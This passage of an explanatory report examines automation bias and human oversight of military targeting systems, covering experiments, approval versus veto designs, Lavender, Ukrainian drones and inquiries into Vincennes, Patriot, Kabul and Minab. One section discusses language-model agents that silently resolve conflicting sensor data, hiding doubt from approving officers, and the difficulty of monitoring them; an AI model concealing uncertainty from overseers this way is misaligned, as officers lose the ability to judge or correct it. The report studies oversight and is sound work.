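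On the same assumptions as before, only about 300 of the public's 718 rejections, and 30 of the cadets' 229, involved keeping a wrong answer despite correct advice. The public would then have missed about 80% of its chances to correct a mistake, and the cadets about half of theirs. These estimates are rough, especially for the cadets, but they undermine the conclusion that the two groups are equally averse to algorithms. The published counts also exaggerate how much more often people reject good advice than follow bad advice.

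### What the cadets' results can support

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI made the cadets more careful, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets did have more background in AI, but in the regression neither that background nor practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The only significant predictor was being a cadet. The cadets' greater care may come from general military training, the kind of person who enters West Point, or the effort they made in a survey sent by their course director. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% took part, for a small amount of course credit.

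The cadets also paid more attention to how the instructions described the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. But the description was unrelated to accuracy in the experiment, because the advice was right or wrong at random in both cases. Paying attention to such descriptions protects an operator only if real test results support them.

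Cadets have not yet served as officers, and a still picture of an aircraft is much simpler than a radar screen during an attack. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task did not depend on familiarity with AI, but the difference in timing could still explain part of the gap. The experiment also could not test omission errors, because participants could correct their answers only after receiving advice.

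Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had earlier examined the attitudes of American military samples towards AI. The Air Force's DASH experiments involved serving battle managers, but the published results cover the speed and quality of decisions, not how often officers accepted a bad recommendation. The cadets' 8.3% is therefore the closest available figure for soldiers, and a crew under attack could do much worse or, with thorough training, better.

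### Do people and machines do better together?

Even an operator who sometimes follows wrong advice may improve the overall result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by a Hedges' *g* of 0.64, which is the difference between the two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 on the same measure.

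The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, with an effect size of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, with an effect size of 0.54. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the same researchers asked people to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the machine.

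On this evidence, soldiers who recognise tanks better than Maven's algorithms do are well placed to benefit from the algorithms' advice. When the software is clearly better than its operator, giving the operator the final say may lower accuracy. But crews will not always know which is better, because snow or an unfamiliar enemy can quickly reverse the ranking.

These averages cover very different tasks and groups of people, and the results varied widely between experiments. A single performance score also doesn't reflect how much worse one kind of error may be than the other. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the findings apply more to advisory systems than to systems that act unless someone stops them.

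*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) argues that human-AI teams should not be judged only by whether they outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. Research that uses this standard ignores the size of the gain and the effort the interaction takes. Vaccaro and colleagues also accept that comparing people who have AI with people who do not is reasonable where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. If a missile battery must have a human decision-maker, it is therefore fair to compare an advised crew with an unaided one, and the average result favours giving the crew advice. If the battery may also fire automatically, its designers need to know how well the machine performs alone.

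Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AutoAnalysis*, they used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 54 experiments supplied the second comparison, and the loss shrank to 0.20 without outliers. The researchers made only small checks of the agents' work. They also excluded simple classifiers, so the update is more relevant to an analyst who reads a language model's summary of a convoy than to an operator who checks the boxes a detector draws around trucks.

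### Training and a second person

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with individuals in a simulator and taught some of them about automation bias. The training reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the machine didn't flag). This makes sense because a person who distrusts a warning can check it, but catching warnings the machine fails to give requires watching everything, which an operator with many other tasks may be unable to do even after good training.

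The crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong instructions and to miss events that the machine had not reported. Calculations that assume two people make errors independently therefore greatly overstate the value of a second reviewer, at least when both people use the same machine and display. Having the second person judge the sensor data before seeing the machine's label could make that person's judgment more independent.

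In the experiment by Mosier and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable, so this does not show that a commander can get the same result by ordering people to be accountable.

Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, propose introducing AI gradually, teaching operators about human weaknesses as well as the machine's limits, and monitoring the operators' performance along with the software's. Christianson and Herdt are serving American officers, and the paper's model is military aviation, where aircrew are constantly evaluated. The paper argues for these proposals but does not test them. A unit could monitor operators by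 inserting recorded false detections and hidden attacks into exercises and counting how many each operator catches. This would also measure omission errors, which do not appear in a record of approved and rejected recommendations.

### Feedback, explanations and displayed confidence

People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out when it was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Berger and colleagues argue that such experiments underestimate what people and AI can achieve together.

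Feedback seems to matter most when the machine also explains its advice, for example by highlighting the part of an image that led to the label "tank". In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and machines together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31. In studies with both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although that estimate rests on 24 results and its credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could be responsible. A plausible reason for the pattern is that explanations make advice more persuasive whether or not it is right, and people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe.

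In war, operators often never learn whether a detection was right. Training with recorded cases can give them that feedback if someone has established the correct answers and the cases resemble what operators will see in the next war.

Evidence on whether explanations help, leaving feedback aside, is inconsistent. In the 2024 meta-analysis, explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output, but they describe this analysis as exploratory. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of automation bias which concludes that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can instead increase misplaced trust. Showing the original video beside the label may therefore help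 more than a fluent written explanation of why the label is right.

The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In the siren example, the software could watch every camera while the operator checked the quarry's blasting schedule and patrol positions. This finding is also only a correlation, and the 2024 meta-analysis included just three experiments that divided the work in advance.

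Showing the machine's confidence is a popular remedy, but it has little support so far, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect. One possible reason is that a score helps only if it is calibrated, and calibration often fails when conditions change. An operator who rightly doubts a detection could drop that doubt if the detector gives a decoy a score of 0.95. A low score, however, may draw attention to a case that deserves a second look.

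## Approval, veto and supervision: how the person's part is designed

How often an operator stops a machine's mistakes also depends on what the machine does while the operator is deciding. In an approval design, the machine acts only if the operator agrees, while in a veto design it acts unless the operator objects. The operator may see the same picture, label and score in both, so the difference matters most when the operator is slow, busy, unsure or out of contact.

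### What happens when the operator does nothing

| | Approval design | Veto design |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator sees | A detection and a request to act | A detection, a planned action and a countdown |
| What the operator must do | Say yes to each action that should go ahead | Say no to each action that should not |
| If the operator does nothing | Nothing happens | The system acts when the countdown ends |
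| Error that silence produces | A real attack goes unanswered | The system acts on a false alarm |
| If the link to the operator fails | The system stops | The system acts, unless its designers made it hold |

Suppose the sensors along a front raise about 9.5 true alarms and 100 false ones a day, and the operator is too busy to answer one alarm in five, whether true or false. With an approval design, about two real attacks a day get no response. With a veto design, the system acts on 20 false alarms a day that nobody has judged. The veto design is far better if the action is a siren and missing an attack is 1,000 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, but the approval design is better if the action is a missile launch and the two errors are equally bad.

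A veto also has to come at the right moment. An operator who steps in early has little evidence that the machine is wrong, but waiting for evidence may leave too little time to act. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods call this the dilemma of management by exception. They studied it with controllers, pilots and dispatchers, using plans for an air traffic system in which aircraft would choose more of their own flight paths and controllers would handle the exceptions.

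### Experiments on consent and exception

Human-factors researchers call the approval design "management by consent" and the veto design "management by exception". Few experiments compare the two directly, and the most relevant ones used drone simulators.

In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, with three people using each of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired the weapons once preset conditions were met, and a box appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand so that the operator could veto the action. Commanders cancelled some targets by text message during the mission, and an operator who overlooked the message could let a drone strike a cancelled target.

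People with the veto version seemed to understand the current situation best, probably because they had less to do. But they struck more wrong targets than people with either intermediate version, as did people with the most basic version, which showed the schedule as a table of text. With three people per version, these differences were not statistically significant. Workload had a clearer effect. The 12 participants struck seven wrong targets in the busy session and one in the quiet session, or about 19% and 4% of the planned opportunities for this mistake.

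The version closest to an approval design predicted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Under heavy workload, operators using it had the worst overall scores because they kept requesting delays for future attacks and neglected the current ones. This may be due more to that particular screen than to approval in general. In an earlier experiment by Heath Ruff and colleagues, with up to four simulated drones, operators performed better and had better awareness with approval than with a veto, but the team's follow-up study found no difference. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that either design is better for every task. Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless doubt that a veto design is suitable for releasing weapons and consider it more appropriate for reconnaissance.

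An approval request usually contains a recommendation, which can mislead. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested this for the Tactical Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. Sixty-four engineering students used a printed table to choose which missile to send to a newly discovered target. Each student did this once with the computer's ranking of the candidate missiles and once without it. For half the students, the briefing included intelligence that the computer could not take into account and that made its top choice wrong.

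Students decided significantly faster with the ranking, but they were not significantly more accurate overall. They made more mistakes when the ranking was wrong than when it was right, although the briefing contained the information they needed. They took no longer to decide when the ranking was wrong, which suggests that the conflict with the briefing prompted few of them to stop and check. The experiment compared a recommendation with no recommendation, so it cannot show whether a veto would have worked better than approval.

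Pilots have trouble with approval too. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight simulated descents in which the aircraft's automation proposed actions that conflicted with the pilots' goals or with instructions from air traffic control. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and so did not stop the action, especially under time pressure. They performed worst when the instruction was sound but the automation carried it out inappropriately. Someone approving a strike could face a similar problem if the target is correct but the software has chosen an unsuitable weapon or route.

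Repeated approval can also become a habit. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) describes a drone experiment in which operators grew used to accepting proposals that were usually correct. With more automation, they attacked more non-targets. Mikey Dickerson, founder of the US Digital Service, gives a medical example in Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, often halted with unclear error messages, and its operators pressed P to continue, sometimes dozens of times a day. Faulty software led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. In one case the operator restarted the machine several times and unknowingly gave the patient repeated overdoses.

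### How many systems one person can supervise

A person who supervises several drones has less time to judge each one. A common estimate of the limit starts from how long a drone can work unattended. If each drone can work for *N* seconds before it needs attention, then needs *I* seconds of attention and waits *W* seconds to get it,

number of drones per person = *N* / (*I* + *W*) + 1

Suppose a drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of an operator's attention. With no waiting, one operator could supervise ten drones. But the operator has to finish with another drone, notice that this one needs help and recall what it was doing. If that takes 20 seconds, the limit falls to four.

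*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* reports that including the time drones spend waiting for an operator lowered estimates of how many drones one operator can control by up to 67%, mainly because operators had lost track of the situation. A veto design should reduce waiting, since drones can continue without an answer, but the time operators needed to regain awareness still lowered the estimate for a highly automated veto design by 36%.

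Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared how many vehicles people had handled in nine studies. When people had some automated help with navigation and approved the main mission decisions, the limit was around four or five. It rose to between 8 and 12 in studies with more automation, which the researchers associate with a veto design. However, in their table they classify the study with the highest number, 12 missiles per person, as using approval for mission decisions. Those missiles flew and navigated by themselves, so much of the gain may come from automating flight, which a designer can do without giving up approval of the attack.

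The comparison is rough because the researchers assigned levels of automation to the studies afterwards, and most studies relied on experts to judge whether performance was acceptable. A more detailed model of attack drones predicted that the best number would be two to four drones per person, and that performance would be much worse beyond about five.

Giving each action its own level of automation can also confuse the operator. Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, describe experiments in which people assigned jobs to drones and then planned their routes. People worked faster when both tasks had similar levels of automation. When the levels differed, they sometimes acted on mistaken beliefs about what the software would do. The same confusion could arise at a base where the camera turns by itself, the operator can veto the siren, and the gun needs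 the operator's approval, so the display should show which rule applies to each action. The experiments did not involve weapons, and an operator may find it easier to tell a siren from a gun than one planning task from another.

### What gives a review substance

One way to reduce the machine's influence is to have the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the machine's answer. The large aircraft-identification experiments had everyone answer first, so they cannot show whether this helped. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, provides more direct evidence from an experiment on choosing ingredients for meals. People followed the computer's wrong suggestions less often when the design made them think first, for example by having them answer before seeing the suggestion, than when it showed the suggestion and an explanation at once. They liked the more effective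 designs less. No comparable test with soldiers reviewing targets appears to be public. Judging first also takes time, which an operator facing a missile may not have.

A reviewer needs access to the raw sensor data to notice that a label is wrong, but may disregard it, as students often did in the simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues. Cummings and Guerlain cite a study in which accurate advice helped pilots deal with ice on their aircraft, but pilots given wrong advice did worse than those given none. The study recommended showing pilots the aircraft's condition instead of telling them what to do, unless the advice is perfectly reliable.

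Cummings and Guerlain chose a similar division for the next Tomahawk prototype. The computer would find the missiles with enough fuel and the right warhead but would not rank them, and the operator would choose among them. This division automates the work that follows clear rules and leaves the operator a choice that may depend on recent intelligence.

Raw data also takes time to check. Ruff and Calhoun report that people took longer to plan routes with high automation because they checked the imperfect software's suggestions. The way the data is displayed can improve decisions. In another of their experiments, people switching between two drones' cameras chose better where to point the camera when they first saw a wider view of the new area from above, even though this delayed the new picture by several seconds.

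A second source helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. A drone video and a soldier's report may independently show trucks at a depot, but two programs that analyse the same phone records are effectively one source. The alarm experiment by Elvers and Elrif supports this principle, but it did not test whether military reviewers use a second source well or measure how often one is available before a strike.

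A minimum review time is easier to write into a rule. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could obtain waivers, and defences that have to react faster would be exempt. The figure comes partly from a laboratory study of automated driving. According to ARI, people in the study needed at least about three seconds to form even a basic picture of the situation, and their understanding improved until about seven.

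A driver locating nearby cars has a much simpler task than an officer judging whether a building is a barracks. ARI also argues that the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless when operators have ten seconds or less, which casts doubt on its own five-second figure. It presents five seconds as the minimum for oversight to be possible, not as enough for good oversight. A fixed delay may stop an operator from approving a strike by reflex, but the operator can still wait for the timer without examining anything.

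Reviewers also need practice at doing the work without the machine. Dickerson argues that people whose only task is to approve a machine's actions lose concentration and, over time, the skills they need to supervise it, but he offers no measurements. No public study appears to have followed target reviewers over months to see how fast their skills fade, or whether regular unaided shifts preserve them. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it, though it finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

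### Lavender: a person at the end of the list

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published accounts by six Israeli intelligence officers of a system called Lavender. The officers said it scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. They also said a person authorised each attack, so an approval design was formally in place.

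One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. For suspected junior militants, the main check was reportedly whether the target was a man. This check would catch a woman on the list but could not tell a militant from a male police officer or a man who had recently acquired a militant's phone. Officers also said they did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had selected the person. Fifty checks of 20 seconds take only about 17 minutes, so more time would have made little difference unless the reviewers also had to look at different evidence.

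The reported error rate of 10% came from a manual check of several hundred names, after which the army approved wide use of the list. If the sample contained 300 names and 30 were wrong, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 14%. The error rate covers people the system wrongly identified as members of an armed group. It excludes civilians killed near a correctly identified target and militants the system missed.

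The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers had direct knowledge of the work, but they spoke anonymously and outsiders cannot check their accounts. Records of how many names reviewers rejected, and why, would help settle the dispute, but the military has not published them.

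A later account held that the confidence level commanders were willing to accept mattered more than how long each check took. One of the officers in the 2024 report had said that the number of people marked kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. In a hypothetical list, if 5% of the first 10,000 names are wrong and commanders lower the threshold to add 10,000 more, of which 20% are wrong, the error rate for the whole list rises to 12.5%. A sample taken before the change would not show the increase. Reviewers who check only whether the target is a man would let nearly all of the added errors through, so the commander who lowers the threshold has more influence over who is attacked than the person who approves each name.

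### Drones that lose their radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone in Ukraine may be unable to intervene at the end of the attack. Pilots usually steer by live video, but near the target, jamming or a hill can cut the radio link, and the drone then misses or crashes. With terminal guidance, the pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works. Software stores the appearance of the marked area, finds it in each new frame and steers the drone towards it.

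In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous guidance raised the success rate of such attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%. At a success rate of 15%, a unit needs nearly seven drones on average for each hit, while at 75% it needs fewer than two. The success rates are estimates from people involved in the war, not results of a controlled test.

In this design the pilot approves the target, and the machine then completes the strike without giving the pilot a veto. If a drone flying at 20 metres per second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can stop it during the 25 seconds before it arrives. In that time a soldier may surrender, a civilian may walk up to the target vehicle, or the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle nearby. Homing missiles have long carried a comparable risk, since many of them cannot be recalled after launch.

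Designers can reduce the risk by having the drone abandon the attack if it loses sight of the marked object or has flown too long without a link. Each rule will also prevent some valid strikes. Both sides in the war also use drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming cannot disrupt. The pilot can see the target and turn the drone away until the last moment, though the cable adds weight, limits range and can snag or break.

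The person's part changes much more if the drone also selects the target. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), AI-guided drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to do this when Russian jamming prevents direct control. British defence officials are also considering whether to drop the requirement that a person always choose the target. Jamming is a strong argument for letting a drone finish an attack that a pilot has already approved. It is a weaker argument for letting the drone choose a new target, because no person would have judged beforehand whether that target was correct. ARI calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but points out that nobody can then stop a mistaken attack.

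### Language-model agents on a targeting staff

Approval may also lose its value long before the weapon nears its target. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, the philosopher Davidovic (2026) makes this argument about agents built on large language models. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, plans the steps, uses other software or sensors to carry them out, and continues until its own checks indicate that the goal has been met. Davidovic concludes that militaries cannot justifiably use these agents to combine battlefield data or manage lethal operations under current and foreseeable conditions.

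In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that a hostage may be in one of several trucks and asks the agent to find out which. The agent might search every available camera, detect a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothes and identify the most likely truck. With older software, someone would have had to define that search in advance. Davidovic uses "initiative" for the agent's ability to decide what to look for and when it has seen enough, and "interpretation" for its ability to decide what unclear or conflicting information means.

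An AI agent can settle a question before the approving officer sees it. Suppose radar measures a vehicle at 45 miles per hour and a camera measures one at 38. The agent may attribute the difference to the sensors' delays and angles, and show a single vehicle. If there were two, the officer would see no sign that anything was in doubt. Agents also break a broad order into smaller goals and remember earlier results, so a judgment made hours ago can affect what they recommend now.

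The most direct reply is that a person still makes the final decision to attack. Davidovic compares this person to a prosecutor who receives the evidence against a suspect from a police officer, but not a video that supports his alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer's selection of evidence largely determined the outcome. Others reply that people exercise judgment when they design and test the agent. Davidovic thinks the agent's behaviour in the field depends too much on its own reasoning and memory for those earlier judgments to explain a particular result. A third reply is that a person could monitor the agent. She answers that nobody can follow thousands of data streams at once, and that a second AI system to watch the first would raise the same problem.

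Her argument also applies in part to older systems. Annett and Giordano (2026) observe in *Losing the Loop* that AI systems constrain a person's judgment whenever they rank and filter information beforehand. Maven's detectors already determine which boxes an analyst sees. Davidovic's stronger point is that an agent may apply a different standard each time, whereas an officer can look up a fixed filter's rule and learn what it leaves out.

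The prosecutor example suggests a partial remedy, because a prosecutor who can demand the whole file is harder to mislead. An agent's display could list the reports it rejected, the sensors it chose not to use and the conflicts it resolved. An officer could examine these for an important target, but not for a thousand targets a day. Davidovic considers a ban unrealistic. She proposes new testing methods, comparisons between several models and some controls that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. She also wants governments to stop treating a person's formal presence as proof of safety.

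No experiment has yet established how much judgment an approver loses. Davidovic says it is unclear how far militaries have taken such uses, and she finds no public evidence that Lattice, the American company Anduril's battle-management software, relies on a language-model agent. But the Pentagon's strategy of January 2026 calls for agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and its innovation unit has offered $100 million for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. A military could test her claim before fielding such systems. It could give some officers an agent's summary that omits a key report, give others the full file, and compare how many in each group approve the strike.

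## Misidentifications in service and what inquiries found

Experiments can measure how often volunteers follow wrong advice, but the volunteers are not firing missiles or facing an enemy. The main evidence of how sensors, software and crews fail together in war comes from inquiries into real attacks on the wrong target. The four cases below differ widely in how much time there was to identify the target. The captain of the Vincennes had less than five minutes, and one Patriot crew had about a minute. Analysts watched a car in Kabul for hours, and the record behind the strike in Minab had been wrong for years.

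### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down with two missiles, killing nearly 300 people.

The ship's radar accurately tracked the airliner as it climbed along a civilian air corridor. The ship's other main source of information was identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query that an aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The airliner answered in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. But an operator's console also registered at least one reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

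The airliner had not sent that reply. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave a possible explanation in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). The operator had set the console to receive replies from the distance of Bandar Abbas. Selecting an aircraft on the screen did not make this setting track it, so the operator had to move the setting by hand as the airliner flew on. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, and the console may have picked up another aircraft's reply.

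CSET writes that Aegis, the ship's combat system, identified the plane as a civilian aircraft, and Kahn and colleagues say that the crew dismissed a correct identification. Crowe's endorsement contradicts this. He agreed that the sensor data were accurate, but wrote that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to recognise an aircraft's type, which was still "a matter for human judgment". The crew first designated the contact "unidentified assumed hostile". Crowe was defending the crew, so he is not a neutral source, but CSET's own table of Aegis functions supports him. It lists automatic labels such as friend, unknown and hostile, but no function that tells an airliner from a fighter. The case is therefore a poor example of algorithm aversion, because the crew misread good data rather than rejecting a machine's correct advice.

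After the Mode II reply, the operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the room disputed the label. When the airliner was between 15 and 12 miles away, another crew member reported that it was losing altitude, although it was still climbing and had passed 13,000 feet by the time the ship fired. Three others supported him, and the investigation could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain, Will Rogers, gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute and had not answered repeated radio warnings.

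The crew of a nearby warship, the Sides, correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes launched, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, a secondary account. If so, the available data were good enough for a correct judgment, at least by a crew under less pressure. The Vincennes was manoeuvring at 30 knots with a jammed gun and at least two groups of gunboats to fight.

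Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found that the crew had misinterpreted Aegis data on altitude, speed and bearing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had first told the public the plane was diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its usual corridor. Fogarty found that it was instead climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour inside the corridor.

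Crowe later argued that none of the crew's errors was critical. Without the F-14 label, he wrote, the contact would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. By this argument, the default designation mattered more than the mistaken one. Under that default, the crew had to find proof within five minutes that the aircraft was harmless, and an airliner that did not answer the radio could hardly supply any.

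Crowe also recommended changes to the displays. A sailor who sees an altitude of 12,000 feet on a screen cannot tell whether the aircraft is going up or down unless he remembers an earlier figure to compare it with. Crowe proposed that the Navy consider showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screen in front of the captain.

### Patriot, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, and killed three airmen. In a third incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system.

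Patriot identifies an aircraft or missile from its location, speed, IFF replies and electronic emissions. A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the battery received no valid IFF reply. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met Patriot's broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The software therefore presented the friendly aircraft as a missile heading for the battery.

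The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British inquiry criticised the classification criteria and the crew's training, which had covered generic threats but not false alarms or the threats they were likely to meet in Iraq. The battery was also operating alone, without the usual communications links through which others might have corrected the mistake.

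CSET reports that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and an operator approved engaging a wrongly identified track. Adding an approval step would not have prevented those shots because one was already in place.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. According to CSET, the Board explained the incidents with the "Swiss cheese" model, in which each safeguard has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some failures were human and others mechanical. The Board also found that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software did not suit the mission.

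The model predicts a low rate of combined failure only if the safeguards fail independently. If a battery has four independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten, all four fail together one time in 10,000. If one of them is an operator who always accepts the machine's label, only three are left, and the rate rises to one in 1,000. If, of the remaining three, IFF failure also causes the wrong classification, as it partly did with the Tornado, those two act more like a single safeguard, and the rate approaches one in 100.

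The mix of aircraft and missiles in the sky also affects how many warnings are false. Suppose a battery tracks ten enemy missiles and 10,000 friendly flights during a campaign. If it identifies every missile but also labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it will produce ten correct warnings and ten false ones. Crews who had trained mostly against simulated missile raids would have no reason to expect that half of the reported missiles were friendly aircraft.

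CSET attributes the crews' trust in the machine to the Army's choices. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, on the grounds that a ballistic missile leaves operators very little time. Critics found that training emphasised rote drills over judgment, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews little reason to doubt it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the system for the Army, has also argued that crews had too little training to supervise the automation they nominally controlled.

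### How the Army and the Navy run similar automation

CSET compares Patriot with Aegis because the two have much the same functions, while the services that operate them give people different roles.

| Function | Aegis (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | A sailor labels each track from its location, speed, IFF reply and emissions | An operator does the same |
| Automatic identification | Separate rules query IFF, label tracks and remove suspected clutter from the display | The system labels tracks |
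| Recommended engagement | The system finds threats and tells the crew to engage them manually | The system finds and ranks threats for manual engagement |
| Automatic engagement | The system fires at targets that meet set criteria unless a person halts it | The system does the same |

The Navy involves several qualified sailors in identifying a track, and they can do this manually even when Aegis is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells crews to get as many air units as possible to look at a contact that does not reply. The Army, by contrast, expected Patriot crews to fight in automatic mode and trained them to react quickly.

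CSET concludes that an organisation can build a preference for either the machine or the human into the same technology, and that neither preference prevents every accident. The documents support the first point well, but they give less support to a comparison of results because CSET does not report how many contacts each system handled or how many each service identified correctly. The Navy manual appeared three years after the Vincennes incident, so it may reflect lessons from the incident more than the training that Rogers's crew received.

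Distrust of the equipment does not always lead to caution either. Under the same manual, crews who are short of time and receive no correct IFF reply "must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that followed this instruction would endanger an airliner with a broken transponder, however much the crew distrusted its equipment.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, an American drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces expected another attack and had intelligence that it might involve a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul.

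Drones followed Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, for about eight hours as he drove colleagues around the city, stopped at his employer's office and loaded containers of water. The cameras worked as intended. Kraus notes that Maven played no part, so people made the identification. They mistook one of his stops for a visit to a militant safe house and the water containers for explosives.

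Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and attributed it to errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found that the video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, though a viewer not looking for one could easily have missed it. His recommendations included having a separate team challenge the analysts' interpretation before a strike.

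The threshold rule for alarms also explains why hours of suspicious behaviour can be weak evidence. Suppose one white Corolla in 1,000 carried a bomb that day, and the analysts saw six actions, each twice as common among bombers as among other drivers. If the actions were independent, they would multiply the odds of a bomb by 64 (2 to the sixth power), which would still leave the odds at about 16 to 1 against. The actions were probably not independent, because one innocent explanation, that Ahmadi was doing his job, accounted for all six. A call to his employer might have corrected this problem, which more hours of the same video could not do.

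### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, an attack destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) naval base, and its building had once been part of that base.

The physical evidence points to the United States. The Intercept (2026) described a video that shows a cruise missile hitting the base while smoke rises from the school. The investigative group Bellingcat identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which no other party to the war uses. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States at fault. A US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation also pointed to the United States.

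According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, satellite images showed the site's change from base to school, including new walls, separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, some of them visible years before the attack. An intelligence analyst reportedly noted changes in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility.

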